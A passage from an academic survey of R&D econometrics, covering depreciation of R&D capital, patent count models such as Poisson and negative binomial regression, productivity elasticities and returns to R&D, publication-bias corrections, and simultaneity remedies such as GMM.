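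The lowest positive estimates come from directly observed revenues. *Econometric evidence on the depreciation of innovations* (de Rassenfosse and Jaffe, 2018) uses a survey of revenues from inventions associated with Australian patents and finds depreciation of only 2 to 7% a year. The market-value estimates may be higher partly because money spent on failed projects enters the R&D stock and loses its value almost at once, whereas the survey covers only inventions that were good enough for a patent application. For the firm in the table, a rate of 5% would raise the stock from 500 to 1,000 and lower the net return from 17% to 11%.

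Li and Hall (2020), in *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, estimated depreciation rates for major American high-technology industries by modelling the profits that firms expect from R&D. Using government data for 1987–2007, they found that rates varied by industry and were generally above 15%. The official US accounts have also moved away from a single rate. The trial R&D accounts of 2007 already varied the rate by industry.

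Most academic studies have nevertheless kept to 15%, the rate that Griliches settled on in his early work. It became the convention because changing it made little difference to the estimated elasticities, and using the same rate makes studies easier to compare. The evidence supports 15% as a convenient rate for estimating γ, but it is a weak basis for calculating a rate of return, especially in fields such as electronics, where most estimates of the depreciation rate are much higher.

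### From spending to results

The stock formula assumes that R&D has its largest effect immediately. At 15% depreciation, a dollar of R&D counts in full in the year the firm spends it, as 85 cents the next year and as 72 cents the year after. Real projects take longer to have an effect because the research can take several years, the firm then has to decide whether to use the result, and customers need time to adopt a new product. Griliches expected the effect on a firm's productivity to follow a rough bell shape, peaking after three to five years, with the firm keeping little of the benefit to itself after ten.

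Survey estimates of the lag between R&D and its results are broadly consistent. In a 1982 survey, 45% of companies said a new product typically reached the market one to two years after development began, 40% said two to five years, and 5% said longer. Statistical estimates vary much more. The best-fitting lag was two years in a study of forest products and 20 years in a study of how industries' own research affects their productivity growth.

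The scatter is unsurprising, because firms change their research budgets slowly. In Hall's data, the logarithm of R&D has a correlation of 0.99 with its value one year earlier and 0.97 with that of two years earlier. With correlations this high, a regression cannot separate the effects of different years' spending on output. Most researchers therefore use the current or start-of-year stock, and often their data cover too few years for anything else. This choice matters little for comparisons between firms, since a firm with a large budget now usually had one three years ago.

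A delay between research and the income it produces lowers the return. Suppose a dollar of research earns 32 cents a year, declining by 15% annually. If the income starts at once, the return, meaning the interest rate at which the project breaks even, is 17%. If it starts two years later, the return is only about 11%. Economists had estimated private returns of 30 to 45% for the late 1950s and early 1960s. Returns that high should have led American manufacturers to do more research, yet they kept their own R&D spending at 1.9% of sales between 1963 and 1974. Pakes and Schankerman thought this could be partly because delays and fast decay had been left out of the estimates.

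### The price of research

Research is largely skilled work, so a general price index is a doubtful deflator for R&D spending. The US National Science Foundation was using one in the 1970s. The Battelle institute's alternative tracked total cost per scientist, so it rose when laboratories bought more equipment for each scientist, even if prices hadn't changed. Griliches recommended S. Jaffe's proposal to combine an index of labour compensation with a general price index for companies.

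Suppose pay is half the cost of research and rises by 6% a year, while other prices rise by 2%. The combined index rises by 4%. Deflating with the general index would overstate the growth of real R&D by about two percentage points a year, and after 20 years the estimate of real R&D would be nearly 50% too high. Even so, Hall and colleagues found that the choice of deflator had made little difference in practice. In a panel of firms, an error in a common price index changes every firm's measured R&D by the same proportion, so constants for each year absorb most of it. A study of one country over several decades can't remove the error this way.

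Greater demand for research can also make it more expensive. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, used survey data on the pay of American scientists and engineers. Their number responds little to demand in the short run, so much of the extra government spending on R&D went into higher wages, particularly for defence-related specialists such as physicists and aeronautical engineers. Goolsbee calculated that economists who ignore the wage increases may overstate the effects of R&D policy by 30 to 50%. On that basis, a programme that appears to produce 10% more research actually produces about 7% more. Firms without government contracts must also pay the higher wages, so they may do less research. Comparing firms that did and did not receive public money would miss the wage increase because it affects both groups.

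Dividing spending by researchers' wages corrects for such increases, but only if a year of research work represents the same amount of input throughout the period. Some economists divide by the average wage of male graduates, which expresses research input as an equivalent number of graduates. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college. If so, the equivalent number of graduates exaggerates the growth in research input. Their estimate depends on a model that infers ability from earnings.

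### When new knowledge builds on old

To let the effect of new research depend on what a firm already knows, some researchers have replaced the perpetual inventory formula with a multiplicative one:

K(t) = K(t−1)^σ × R(t)^(1−σ)

Here σ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on existing knowledge. Suppose σ is 0.8 and two firms, one with a stock of 100 and the other with 400, each raise their R&D from 100 to 200. The extra research adds 15 to the first firm's new stock and 45 to the second's. The form also has diminishing returns, since doubling R&D raises the new stock by only 15% in both cases. The drawback is that a single year without research would reduce a firm's stock to zero, while the linear formula would remove only the usual 15% for depreciation.

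Griliches's 1998 essay describes a more general version in which a firm's *new* knowledge depends on its current R&D, its existing stock of knowledge and everyone else's stock. Each stock has its own exponent, which can be negative if earlier discoveries leave less to find or if rivals make discoveries first. The model does not obviously need a separate depreciation rate. Economists cannot observe the stocks, so they substitute past productivity, output or patents, all of which may also influence how much the firm spends on research. For this reason, Griliches found the results interesting but not fully convincing.

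## Estimating how patents respond to R&D

A firm's yearly patent count is a whole number, usually small but occasionally enormous. Hall, Griliches and Hausman (1984), in *Is There a Lag?*, assembled data on 642 American manufacturers that did R&D. In 1976, more than a fifth of them applied for no patents, the median firm applied for three, and the largest patenter applied for 831. Economists have developed special methods for estimating an elasticity from such counts, because the usual regression in logarithms cannot include zeros and can mislead even when there are none.

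### The trouble with logarithms

The logarithm of zero is undefined, but this was only a small problem for Pakes and Griliches because their 121 firms all had substantial research programmes and only 3% of the observations were zeros. They added a dummy variable for the zeros, so the regression in effect estimated a value for them (between 0.1 and 0.7 patents). In a broader sample, most of the observations would need this fix. Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022), in *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, report that about 69% of the companies in Compustat, a standard database of listed firms, receive no patents in a given year.

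Many researchers therefore add one to every count and use log(1 + P). Of 44 papers on firms' yearly patents in three leading finance journals between 2011 and 2020, 25 did so. The coefficient is then the elasticity of 1 + P, which equals the elasticity of P multiplied by E/(1 + E), where E is the expected number of patents. If the true elasticity is 0.6, the estimate would be 0.2 for firms that expect half a patent a year and 0.59 for firms that expect 50. This distortion can also bias the coefficients on other variables. Cohn and colleagues re-estimated six published analyses of patents or toxic emissions with the Poisson method described below, and the main coefficient changed sign in three.

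There is no good reason to add one, rather than some other number, to patent counts before taking logarithms. The percentage change for a firm that goes from no patents to one is undefined, so the added constant determines how large the measured change is. Adding 1 gives an increase of 0.69 in the logarithm, and adding 0.01 gives 4.6. If a subsidy moves one firm in ten from no patents to one and has no effect on the others, the average effect is 0.07 with the first constant and 0.46 with the second. Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, proved that this problem affects every transformation that is defined at zero and behaves like a logarithm for large values. If a policy changes the share of firms with zero patents, rescaling the outcome can produce an estimated effect of any size.

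A regression in logarithms can give a misleading elasticity even when no firm has zero patents. Suppose firms spending $1 million on R&D always get 4 patents, while firms spending $2 million get either 1 or 15, with equal probability. The average doubles from 4 to 8, so the elasticity is 1. But the average logarithm for the second group corresponds to √(1 × 15), or about 3.9 patents, so the regression would give an elasticity slightly below zero. This happens because patents vary more, relative to their average, among the firms that spend more.

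### The Poisson model with firm effects

Poisson regression avoids these problems by assuming a constant elasticity for the expected number of patents, without taking the logarithm of the actual number:

expected patents in year t = c × R(t)^β

Here R is the firm's R&D, β is the elasticity, and c is the firm's own constant, which is high if it patents a lot for its budget. The model treats the actual count as a random draw from a Poisson distribution. If a firm expects λ patents, the probability of getting exactly y is

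e^(−λ) × λ^y / y!

A firm that expects two patents a year will get none in 14% of years, one in 27% and two in another 27%. Zeros are therefore ordinary outcomes and need no special treatment.

With hundreds of firms and only a few years of data, economists would rather not estimate hundreds of constants. Hausman, Hall and Griliches (1984), in *Econometric Models for Count Data with an Application to the Patents-R&D Relationship*, removed them by conditioning on each firm's total patents. That is, they took the total over the whole period as given and modelled only how it was divided between years. The expected share for year t is

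c R(t)^β / [c R(1)^β + … + c R(T)^β] = R(t)^β / [R(1)^β + … + R(T)^β]

and the constant cancels. Take a firm that spends $10 million and then $20 million, and gets 12 patents in the first year and 18 in the second. Patents rose by a factor of 1.5 when R&D doubled, so 2^β = 1.5 and β is 0.58. A firm with the same budgets and 120 and 180 patents has a constant ten times as high but the same β. In a real sample, the estimator chooses the β that best fits all firms' shares. Firms that never patent drop out, since a total of zero cannot be divided into shares.

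In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, but real patent counts usually vary more than that. This does not bias the estimate of β. Brown and Wooldridge (2023) explain in *More Efficient Estimation of Multiplicative Panel Data Models* that the method requires only a correct equation for the expected number. The outcome does not even have to be a whole number. However, researchers must calculate standard errors that allow for the extra variation.

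A more serious requirement is that a firm's R&D in any year be unrelated to its luck in every other year. If a lucky year raises later budgets, conditioning on the total no longer gives a reliable β. In the 1990s, Richard Blundell, Rachel Griffith and John Van Reenen proposed replacing each firm's constant with its average number of innovations before the sample period, which luck during the sample period cannot affect. This method can also estimate dynamic models, in which past innovations influence current ones. Patent records often go back far enough to calculate the average, but young firms have no history to use, and an average over a few years is a noisy measure of a permanent difference between firms.

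Firms with many patents also dominate Poisson estimates, because these measure the percentage change in the average number of patents. If one firm goes from 500 patents to 550 and 99 others stay at one each, the average still rises by 8%. *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance* (2025) questions whether Poisson regression should be the default, because few studies have examined data with both many zeros and unequal variances.

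### The negative binomial model

The negative binomial model allows for extra variation by making the Poisson rate itself random. A firm that expects 10 patents on average might have a rate of 5 in one year and 18 in the next, with the actual count varying around each. In the most common version, the rate follows a gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers, and the variance of the count is

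mean + κ × mean²

With κ = 0.5, the variance for this firm is 60 and the standard deviation is 7.7 patents, compared with 3.2 in the Poisson model. The estimates can be more precise than Poisson estimates if this description of the variance is right, but they may be biased, even in a large sample, if it is wrong.

Hausman and colleagues also developed a version for panel data that conditions on each firm's total number of patents. Oddly, researchers can include an overall constant and characteristics that never change, such as a firm's industry, even though a true firm effect would absorb both. Greene (2007), in *Fixed and Random Effects Models for Count Data*, traced this to the model's use of a single number for each firm to scale the variance of its patents, which does not let the expected number of patents vary freely between firms. The model may therefore fail to remove permanent differences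 in how much firms patent, which was the purpose of including firm effects. The Poisson version does remove them.

### What the panel studies found

In the first of the three classic studies, Pakes and Griliches estimated an elasticity of patents with respect to R&D of about 0.6, adding together the effects of R&D in the same year and the five years before. At that elasticity, a firm that permanently doubled its R&D would eventually get about 50% more patents.

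Hausman and colleagues applied their count models to a similar sample of 128 firms from 1968 to 1974. They found that firms with high R&D intensity also tended to patent more, but most of this correlation disappeared when they controlled for firm size and whether the firm belonged to a scientific industry. Firms were also getting fewer patents from their more recent R&D, as Pakes and Griliches had found using logarithms.

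The third study, by Hall and colleagues, tested how much the results depended on the method. Without firm effects, their estimates of the total elasticity ranged from 0.39 to 0.66. Conditioning on each firm's total patents reduced the estimate to between 0.3 and 0.4. Griliches later summarised the within-firm evidence, including this study's 1986 published version, as an elasticity of 0.3 to 0.6.

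Brown and Wooldridge estimated a smaller elasticity from more recent data on 848 firms in 1996–2003. They used the standard Poisson method and a new one that uses the fact that a firm's surprises tend to persist from year to year. The new method gave a long-run elasticity of 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.38, so the difference from the low end of the earlier range could be due to chance.

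| Study | Firms | Years of patents | Method | Total elasticity (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakes and Griliches | 121 | 1968–75 | Logarithms, firm effects, five lags | 0.61 (0.08) |
| Hall and colleagues | 642 | 1975–79 | Poisson, no firm effects, three lags | 0.58 |
| Hall and colleagues | 642 | 1975–79 | Negative binomial, conditional on totals, three lags | 0.38 |
| Brown and Wooldridge | 848 | 1998–2003 | Poisson, firm effects, two lags | 0.22 (0.10) |
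| Brown and Wooldridge | 848 | 1998–2003 | New method, firm effects, two lags | 0.25 (0.07) |

### Why the lag could not be recovered

Pakes and Griliches estimated that the elasticity of patents was 0.56 with respect to R&D in the same year, roughly zero for each of the four years before that, and 0.19 for R&D five years earlier. Economists had expected patents to depend on several years of R&D, because research takes time. Pakes and Griliches found the pattern disturbing, because it is hard to see why spending from five years ago should matter when spending from two years ago does not.

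They suspected that the coefficient on the last lag was picking up the effects of even older R&D. A firm's R&D budget is close to a random walk, in which each year's level is the previous year's plus an unpredictable change. The oldest budget in the data is then the best guide to all the earlier ones, and the newer budgets add almost no information about them. Leaving out older R&D therefore inflates only the last coefficient.

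Permanent differences between firms could also inflate the last coefficient, but they should inflate the first one too. Hall and colleagues used this to distinguish between the two explanations. When they controlled for firm effects, the elasticity for same-year R&D stayed between 0.2 and 0.3, while the elasticity for R&D three years earlier fell from about 0.25 to almost zero. They concluded that the firm effects mainly absorbed the influence of R&D from before the sample period. In their summary, same-year R&D contributes about 0.3 to the elasticity, the observed earlier years 0.05, and the unobserved years 0.25.

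The last figure is an inference about years outside the data. In *Patents and R&D*, an earlier version of the study, Hall, Griliches and Hausman (1983) explain that with a short panel it is hard to tell whether firms differ because of their past R&D or for other reasons. Adding more lags did not solve the problem. Among 346 firms with longer records, a regression with seven lags gave an elasticity of 0.34 for the current year and −0.30 for the year before, because R&D budgets in neighbouring years are so similar. Once they controlled for firm effects, only same-year R&D was statistically significant, as Hausman and colleagues had also found.

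Even the same-year relationship between patents and R&D is ambiguous. Successful research may lead a firm both to apply for a patent and to spend money on development in the same year. The economist Paul Stoneman therefore argued that patents are more an input to R&D than an output. Hall and colleagues tested whether patents helped to predict a firm's R&D once its previous R&D was known. Patents from the same year did, but patents from earlier years did not, so there was little sign that past success raised later budgets. Yearly data could not show whether spending or success came first within a year.

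### Why within-firm elasticities are smaller

Comparisons between firms usually give higher elasticities than the within-firm range of 0.3 to 0.6, but the estimates depend on the method. In a large cross-section of firms from 1976, they ranged from 0.35 to 2 because the methods weight large and small firms differently. For firms that spent more than $2 million on R&D, the estimates were about 0.8 to 1.

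The gap could reflect diminishing returns. A firm that expands an existing research programme may have already pursued its best ideas, so each additional dollar yields fewer patents. Large firms could still patent in proportion to their R&D if they have more opportunities for invention. The gap could also arise because firm effects absorb the influence of older R&D. If so, a within-firm estimate leaves out part of the long-run response, and adding back the inferred 0.25 would raise it from about 0.35 to 0.6.

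Griliches emphasised a third explanation, that yearly changes in R&D are a poor measure of changes in the spending that leads to patents. So much of the yearly movement comes from later development that even a perfectly accurate R&D figure measures this spending with a large error, which biases the estimated elasticity towards zero.

To see how much this might matter, Griliches considered running the regression the other way, with R&D as the outcome. Imagine that a firm's R&D typically changes by 10% a year and its patents by 20%, and that the correlation between the two changes is 0.3. The ordinary regression gives an elasticity of patents with respect to R&D of

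0.3 × 20/10 = 0.6

The reverse regression gives an elasticity of R&D with respect to patents of

0.3 × 10/20 = 0.15

Regressing R&D on patents gives a coefficient of 0.15, and its reciprocal implies that 1% more R&D produces 6.7% more patents. This estimate is correct if the only error is in R&D, in which case the ordinary regression of patents on R&D understates the true elasticity. If the only error is in patents, the ordinary regression is correct and the reciprocal is too high. With errors in both, the true elasticity lies between the two estimates.

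In the actual data, the reverse coefficient was about 0.1 to 0.2, which implies an elasticity of 5 to 10 and strongly increasing returns. Griliches did not take this seriously, because patents fluctuate so much at random that the reverse coefficient would be low in any case. But he did not trust the 0.3 to 0.6 from the ordinary regression either, since the mismatch between yearly R&D and patentable research could account for the apparent diminishing returns. Comparing larger firms with one another gives a much narrower range of elasticities, because their patents and R&D are more closely correlated. The reverse coefficient there was 0.76, which implies an elasticity of 1.3, so the range includes constant returns. For changes within a firm, Griliches called the evidence of diminishing returns "suggestive but not conclusive".

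## Estimating how productivity responds to R&D

Patent counts cannot show whether research paid for itself, so economists relate R&D to a firm's output after allowing for its labour and physical capital. They use two regressions, which come from the same production function but make different assumptions about what all firms have in common.

### Two regressions from one function

The first regression is the Cobb-Douglas function in logarithms, with R&D capital as an input. It assumes that the elasticity of output with respect to R&D capital, γ, is the same for every firm.

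The second explains the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), which is the part of output growth that labour and physical capital do not account for. Suppose a firm's output grows by 5%, its labour by 2% and its physical capital by 4%, and labour makes up 70% of its costs. TFP growth is then 5 − 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 2.4%. Growth in R&D capital contributes γ × ΔK/K to this. Since γ equals ρK/Y, where ρ is the gross return, the contribution is also ρ × ΔK/Y. If economists ignore depreciation, they can replace ΔK with this year's spending, R:

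TFP growth = λ + ρ × R/Y

Here λ is the progress common to all firms, and the regression assumes that the return ρ is the same for all of them. If TFP grows one percentage point faster in firms that spend 5% of output on R&D than in firms that spend 1%, the estimated return is 1/4, or 25%.

The two assumptions conflict when R&D intensity varies widely. In a sample of large American firms that Griliches and Mairesse (1998) studied in *Productivity and R&D at the Firm Level*, first published in 1984, oil companies spent 0.7% of sales on R&D and firms in science-based industries such as drugs and computers spent 5%. If R&D grows by 5% a year and depreciates by 15%, R&D capital is five times yearly spending, which gives these conversions:

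| | Oil | Science-based |
|---|---|---|
| R&D capital / sales | 0.035 | 0.25 |
| Gross return, if the elasticity is 0.08 everywhere | 229% | 32% |
| Elasticity, if the gross return is 25% everywhere | 0.009 | 0.063 |

An oil company that could earn 229% would surely do more research, which favours the assumption of a common return. Crépon and Mairesse supported this view in 1993, when they let the elasticity vary and found that it rose with R&D intensity. But Hall found in the same year that the return regression's results changed greatly with small changes in the sample. Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen explain in their 2009 survey that firms choose R&D by the return they expect, which may well be similar everywhere, whereas economists measure the return firms actually got.

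Converting an average elasticity into an average return is also risky. If half the firms in a sample resembled the oil companies and half the science-based ones, the average of Y/K would be 16.3, so an elasticity of 0.08 would imply a return of 130%. Dividing 0.08 by the average of K/Y, which is 0.14, would give only 56%. Many published returns use the first calculation, and a few firms with very little R&D can make them very high.

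These regressions usually measure output as sales divided by an industry price index, so measured output includes any premium a firm can charge for a better product. Suppose a firm must cut its price by 0.25% to sell 1% more. Producing 1% more then raises revenue by only about 0.75%, while an improvement that would attract 1% more demand at the old price lets the firm charge 0.25% more for the same quantity. If 1% more R&D capital raises production by 0.06% and demand by 0.12%, the measured elasticity is 0.75 × 0.06 + 0.25 × 0.12 = 0.075. This elasticity is appropriate for estimating a private return, because the firm profits from both effects, but it does not measure physical productivity.

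### What the studies have found

In the studies that Hall and colleagues reviewed, the elasticity of output with respect to R&D capital ranges from 0.01 to 0.25 and centres on about 0.08. They conclude that private gross returns to R&D in developed economies over the previous half century were strongly positive, possibly as high as 75% but more likely 20 to 30%.

Within-firm elasticities are usually lower than cross-section ones, and many are not statistically significant. Cross-section estimates also tend to fall when researchers add a constant for each industry. The constants could remove a bias, because industries differ in many ways that affect productivity. But some industries do more research because they have better technological opportunities, so the constants may also absorb part of the true return.

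### Why within-firm estimates are fragile

Griliches and Mairesse had data on 133 firms for 1966–77. Comparing firms with one another, they estimated an elasticity of 0.07, close to the 0.06 that Griliches had found in an earlier and larger sample. The within-firm estimates depended on choices that should have mattered much less:

| Within-firm regression | Elasticity |
|---|---|
| All firms, assuming constant returns to scale | 0.15 |
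| All firms, without that assumption | 0.08 |
| 77 science-based firms, assuming constant returns | 0.11 |
| The same, without that assumption | 0.02 |
| Science-based firms without mergers, assuming constant returns | −0.03 |
| All 77, assuming constant returns and fixing the effects of physical capital and time | 0.08 |

(Constant returns to scale means that doubling every input, including R&D capital, doubles output.)

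The main difficulty was that R&D capital, physical capital and time all rose smoothly together, so a higher estimated effect for one meant a lower estimate for another. The estimated R&D elasticity was 0.50 for the computer industry and −0.32 for instruments, neither of which is believable.

This could easily have led Griliches and Mairesse to a false conclusion about the productivity slowdown of the 1970s. When they fixed the elasticity of physical capital at 0.25, the R&D elasticity for science-based firms fell from 0.17 in 1966–71 to 0.02 in 1972–77, which suggested that research had almost stopped raising productivity. But the same regression implied that other technical progress had accelerated from 0.3% to 3.4% a year, contrary to everything else that was known. When they also fixed the rate of this progress at 2.5% a year, the R&D elasticity was about 0.08 in both periods. They took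 this as a sign that the data could not establish a decline, but not as strong evidence that the elasticity was 0.08.

Mergers also made the result hard to interpret. About one firm in five had grown suddenly, usually because it had bought another company, and these firms accounted for the positive within-firm result. Griliches and Mairesse argued against dropping them because these firms' research had apparently been very effective. But successful companies may have both bought competitors and expanded their laboratories, in which case the correlation would exaggerate the effect of R&D.

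Griliches and Mairesse suspected that the regressions overstated labour's contribution, because firms hire more people when output rises. They therefore estimated output and employment separately, each as a function of physical and R&D capital. If the true elasticities are 0.6 for labour and 0.1 for R&D capital, the R&D coefficient in both equations should be 0.1/(1 − 0.6) = 0.25, since a more productive firm also hires more workers. The within-firm coefficients were large and mostly significant. However, the coefficient on physical capital was much lower than they expected, so the method did not solve every problem.

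In *Productivity and R&D at the Firm Level in French Manufacturing*, a companion study of 182 firms over 1972–77, Cunéo and Mairesse obtained within-firm estimates that were significant and plausible in size. They attributed the improvement over the American results largely to better measurement.

*Exploring the relationship between R&D and productivity in French manufacturing firms* (Hall and Mairesse, 1995) compared the usual methods on a single dataset from the 1980s. Correcting for double counting made an important difference. A firm's researchers normally appear twice in the data, once in its total employment and once in its R&D capital, which includes their salaries. If ten of a firm's 100 employees are researchers, the regression attributes the output of ordinary workers to those ten, and attributes to R&D capital only what they add beyond that. The estimated return to R&D is therefore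 an "excess" return. Removing researchers from employment and laboratory equipment from physical capital makes it a total return.

Hall and Mairesse concluded that R&D capital had a fairly robust positive effect on productivity and that the elasticity regression was preferable to the return regression. They also found that the effect was correlated with permanent differences between firms or industries, which helps explain why within-firm estimates are lower.

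The figure still depended heavily on the method. Ugur, Trushin and colleagues (2015), in *R&D and productivity in OECD firms and industries*, list 76 estimates from Hall and Mairesse's study. The cross-section elasticities lie between 0.18 and 0.25, but the within-firm elasticities range from about zero to 0.32, and the returns range from −1% to 34%. Because one set of firms can produce so many defensible estimates, readers need to know how researchers choose which to report.

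### Correcting for publication bias

Journals prefer statistically significant results, and researchers may try different regressions until they get a significant one. An estimate from a small sample has a large standard error, so the estimate must be large to be significant. If researchers and journals select results this way, the least precise estimates will be the highest on average.

Ugur and colleagues tested for this pattern in a meta-analysis, a statistical study of other studies' results. They searched nine databases and collected 1,258 estimates from 65 studies of firms and industries in OECD countries, published between 1980 and July 2013. They then related each estimate to its standard error (SE), giving more weight to precise estimates. For cross-section elasticities, the relationship was

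expected estimate = 0.067 + 1.37 × SE

A study with a standard error of 0.05 would therefore report about 0.135 on average, and one with a standard error of 0.01 about 0.08. The 0.067 is what a perfectly precise study would find. Simulations by other researchers suggest that this line corrects too much when there is a real effect, so Ugur and colleagues prefer a version that uses the square of the standard error:

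| | Estimates | First correction | Preferred correction | Standard deviation between studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-section elasticity | 440 | 0.067 | 0.079 | 0.053 |
| Within-firm or within-industry elasticity | 468 | 0.046 | 0.057 | 0.052 |
| Gross private return | 350 | 7.2% | 11.7% | 4.9 points |

The corrected elasticities are close to the survey's central figure of 0.08, but the return is only about half of the survey's 20 to 30%. Jarle Møen and Helge Thorsen reached a similar result from a different selection of 94 elasticities and returns, based on the median estimates from 41 studies. According to Ugur and colleagues, Møen and Thorsen's average return fell from 18.2% to 13.8% after correction. The correction may go too far, because small samples could also give high estimates if they came mainly from industries where R&D was unusually productive.

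In a later version of their paper, with 1,253 estimates, Ugur and colleagues separated firms from industries and put the private return for firms at 14%. This is less than the 15% depreciation rate that most of the original studies assumed. Taken literally, it would mean R&D typically lost money, which is hard to reconcile with firms continuing to invest in it for decades.

They think the estimates are more likely to be too low. The return regression usually ignores depreciation, which lowers the estimate, and it compares R&D with productivity growth in the same year, although projects take years to pay off. In 1991 Griliches and Mairesse called such estimates only "distant reflections" of the true return and guessed that they were about half of it. If so, 14% would become 28%, which is within the survey's range. A return of 20 to 30% is therefore still plausible, but it depends partly on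 a guess about timing and is less certain than the large number of studies might suggest.

After allowing for sampling error, the underlying cross-section elasticity still has a standard deviation of 0.053 between studies. If the elasticities are normally distributed, about two-thirds lie between 0.03 and 0.13. Some of this variation may come from differences in the studies' methods rather than in the economies they cover. Controlling for the characteristics that Ugur and colleagues recorded, including both methods and settings, reduces the standard deviation to 0.043, so these characteristics account for about a third of the variance.

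One of these characteristics was the measure of output. Studies that use value added (sales minus purchased materials) report higher elasticities, by 0.045 in cross-sections. If a firm buys materials worth half its sales, the same dollar gain from R&D is twice as large as a percentage of value added as it is as a percentage of sales, so the elasticity doubles.

### Estimating returns from costs

Some economists estimate how R&D reduces costs instead of how it raises output. They assume a firm chooses its labour and materials to minimise the cost of producing a given output. Cost then depends on input prices, output and the firm's existing capital, including R&D capital. If one more dollar of R&D capital lets the firm produce the same output with 20 cents less labour and materials each year, the gross return is 20%. Most estimates in Hall and colleagues' survey are between 10% and 20%, although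 those for some Canadian industries are higher.

This approach also estimates how quickly firms adjust their research. Expanding a laboratory takes time because the firm has to find researchers and set up projects. Its R&D capital may therefore stay below the desired level for years, and the return on more research remains high until the gap closes. Bernstein and Mohnen estimated in 1998 that American industry closed only 5% of this gap in the first year, compared with 41% in Japan. Other estimates of this speed vary widely, and many are not statistically different from zero.

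The cost approach also lets the return vary with prices and output, instead of fixing either the return or the elasticity. But economists must assume that firms minimise costs and plan their investment correctly. In a typical model, R&D earns a normal return by assumption once a firm has stopped adjusting. The method also needs variation in input prices, which is rarely available for single firms, so most studies use industry data. Many studies leave out a time trend, so they may attribute other technical progress to R&D.

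### Are returns constant?

On the surface, differences between sectors support Hall and colleagues' warning that measuring returns "is not a search for a 'scientific constant'". In 1981 Albert Link estimated returns for large firms that ranged from 25% in chemicals to 160% in transport equipment. Ugur and colleagues found returns about 8 percentage points higher in R&D-intensive firms and industries, though the difference was only weakly significant. They suggest these firms may be better at using research or may have enough market power to charge more for its results.

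Price statistics can create such differences too. In 1994 Griliches estimated a 36% return on R&D across American industries for 1973–89. Without the computer industry, the estimate fell to 13%. Computers were the only industry whose official price index allowed for better quality, so improved products counted fully as higher output only in that industry. When Griliches also corrected the figures for semiconductors and drugs, the estimate rose to 35% even without computers.

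Returns also vary with the type of research and who funds it. Most studies find higher returns to developing new production methods than to developing new products, perhaps because price indices miss much of the improvement in products. Returns to government-funded R&D are about 20 percentage points lower in Ugur and colleagues' meta-analysis. Much of this money goes to defence and health, where the benefits may not appear in a firm's measured output.

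Evidence on changes over time is mixed. *Estimating the Productivity of Research and Development* (Mairesse and Hall, 1996) used panels of about 1,000 manufacturing firms each in France and the United States, which covered over half of R&D spending in each country. It found that R&D's contribution to productivity growth appeared to decline during the 1980s. But Ugur and colleagues found no significant difference between estimates centred before and after 1980. Their test might miss a temporary decline because it divides more than half a century of data into only two periods.

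Comparisons between countries are even less secure. Mairesse and Sassenou (1991), in *R&D and Productivity*, report cross-section elasticities of 0.18 for American science-based firms and 0.21 for French ones, but only the French estimate is corrected for double counting. Without the correction, the French figure is 0.11, below the American one. Ugur and colleagues found no significant differences between France, Germany, Britain and other OECD countries, but found returns about 4 percentage points lower in the United States. However, their tables list Hall and Mairesse's French firms as American. If the regressions used the same labels, some of the evidence for lower American returns comes from French firms.

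## Finding and correcting the biases in R&D regressions

Regressions of output on R&D can go wrong in five main ways. Firms decide how much research to do based on their prospects, R&D figures contain errors, researchers are counted twice in the data, samples leave out certain kinds of firm, and sales are not the same as output. Some of these problems raise the estimated effect of R&D and others lower it, so an estimate can look plausible because its errors cancel out.

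### Simultaneity

Simultaneity usually makes the estimated effect of R&D too high, because a firm with good prospects both spends more on R&D and sells more. Using a stock of past R&D reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because an advantage that lasts ten years affects old budgets as well as new ones.

One sign of simultaneity is that the R&D stock at the end of the year has a larger estimated effect than the stock at the start. Only the end-of-year stock includes that year's spending, which may have risen because sales did. Hall and colleagues report this pattern in several studies, especially in estimates based on changes within firms.

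The best remedy would be an instrument such as the price of research, if it varied between firms for reasons unrelated to their success. In 1998 Griliches knew of no good data on such prices, though he thought that taxes might create useful differences between firms, as later studies of tax credits have assumed. Many researchers have instead taken instruments from a firm's own history, such as its R&D budget of three years ago, which an unpredictable shock to this year's output can't have influenced. They usually estimate the elasticities with the Generalized Method of Moments (GMM), which finds the values that leave the shocks as nearly uncorrelated as possible with the instruments.

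GMM has two main versions. Difference GMM regresses changes in output on changes in inputs, with earlier levels as instruments. It tends to be very imprecise, because a firm's past level of R&D is a poor predictor of changes in its budget. System GMM adds equations for the level of output, with earlier changes as instruments. Hall and colleagues note that it is more precise but often gives results close to ordinary least squares (OLS), the standard regression with no correction. This could mean that simultaneity was unimportant, or that system GMM has the same bias as OLS. The added equations assume that a firm's past growth is unrelated to its permanent advantages, so the bias remains if better-managed firms expand their research faster.

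Griliches compared several methods on two samples of American manufacturers:

| Sample | Method | R&D elasticity (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| 676 firms, 1982–87 | OLS | 0.016 (0.004) |
| | Levels, with past changes as instruments for all inputs | 0.025 (0.017) |
| | The same, with instruments only for labour and past output | 0.030 (0.010) |
| | Yearly changes, with past levels as instruments for all inputs | 0.046 (0.017) |
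| 214 firms, four years between 1973 and 1988 | OLS | 0.034 (0.015) |
| | Within firms | 0.099 (0.027) |

The corrected estimates are all higher than the OLS ones. They should be lower if simultaneity were the main problem, so other biases must matter too. Griliches preferred the estimate of 0.030, which assumes that the R&D stock is already fixed when the shock arrives. When he also used instruments for R&D, he could no longer distinguish its effect from zero.

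He also doubted that such instruments identify anything interesting. Past budgets differ because of old changes in demand, slow adjustment and mistakes. Economists usually have no measure of these causes, so they cannot tell whether the differences amount to a useful experiment.

### Inferring productivity from a firm's decisions

Economists can also use a control function, inferring a firm's productivity from its decisions and holding it constant, rather than looking for R&D that is unrelated to productivity. In 1996 Steven Olley and Ariel Pakes proposed using investment. If two firms have the same capital and one invests more, its managers presumably know that it is more productive. The regression therefore includes a flexible function of investment and capital as a stand-in for productivity. Economists first estimate labour's elasticity this way, then subtract labour's contribution from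 output and estimate the elasticities of physical and R&D capital.

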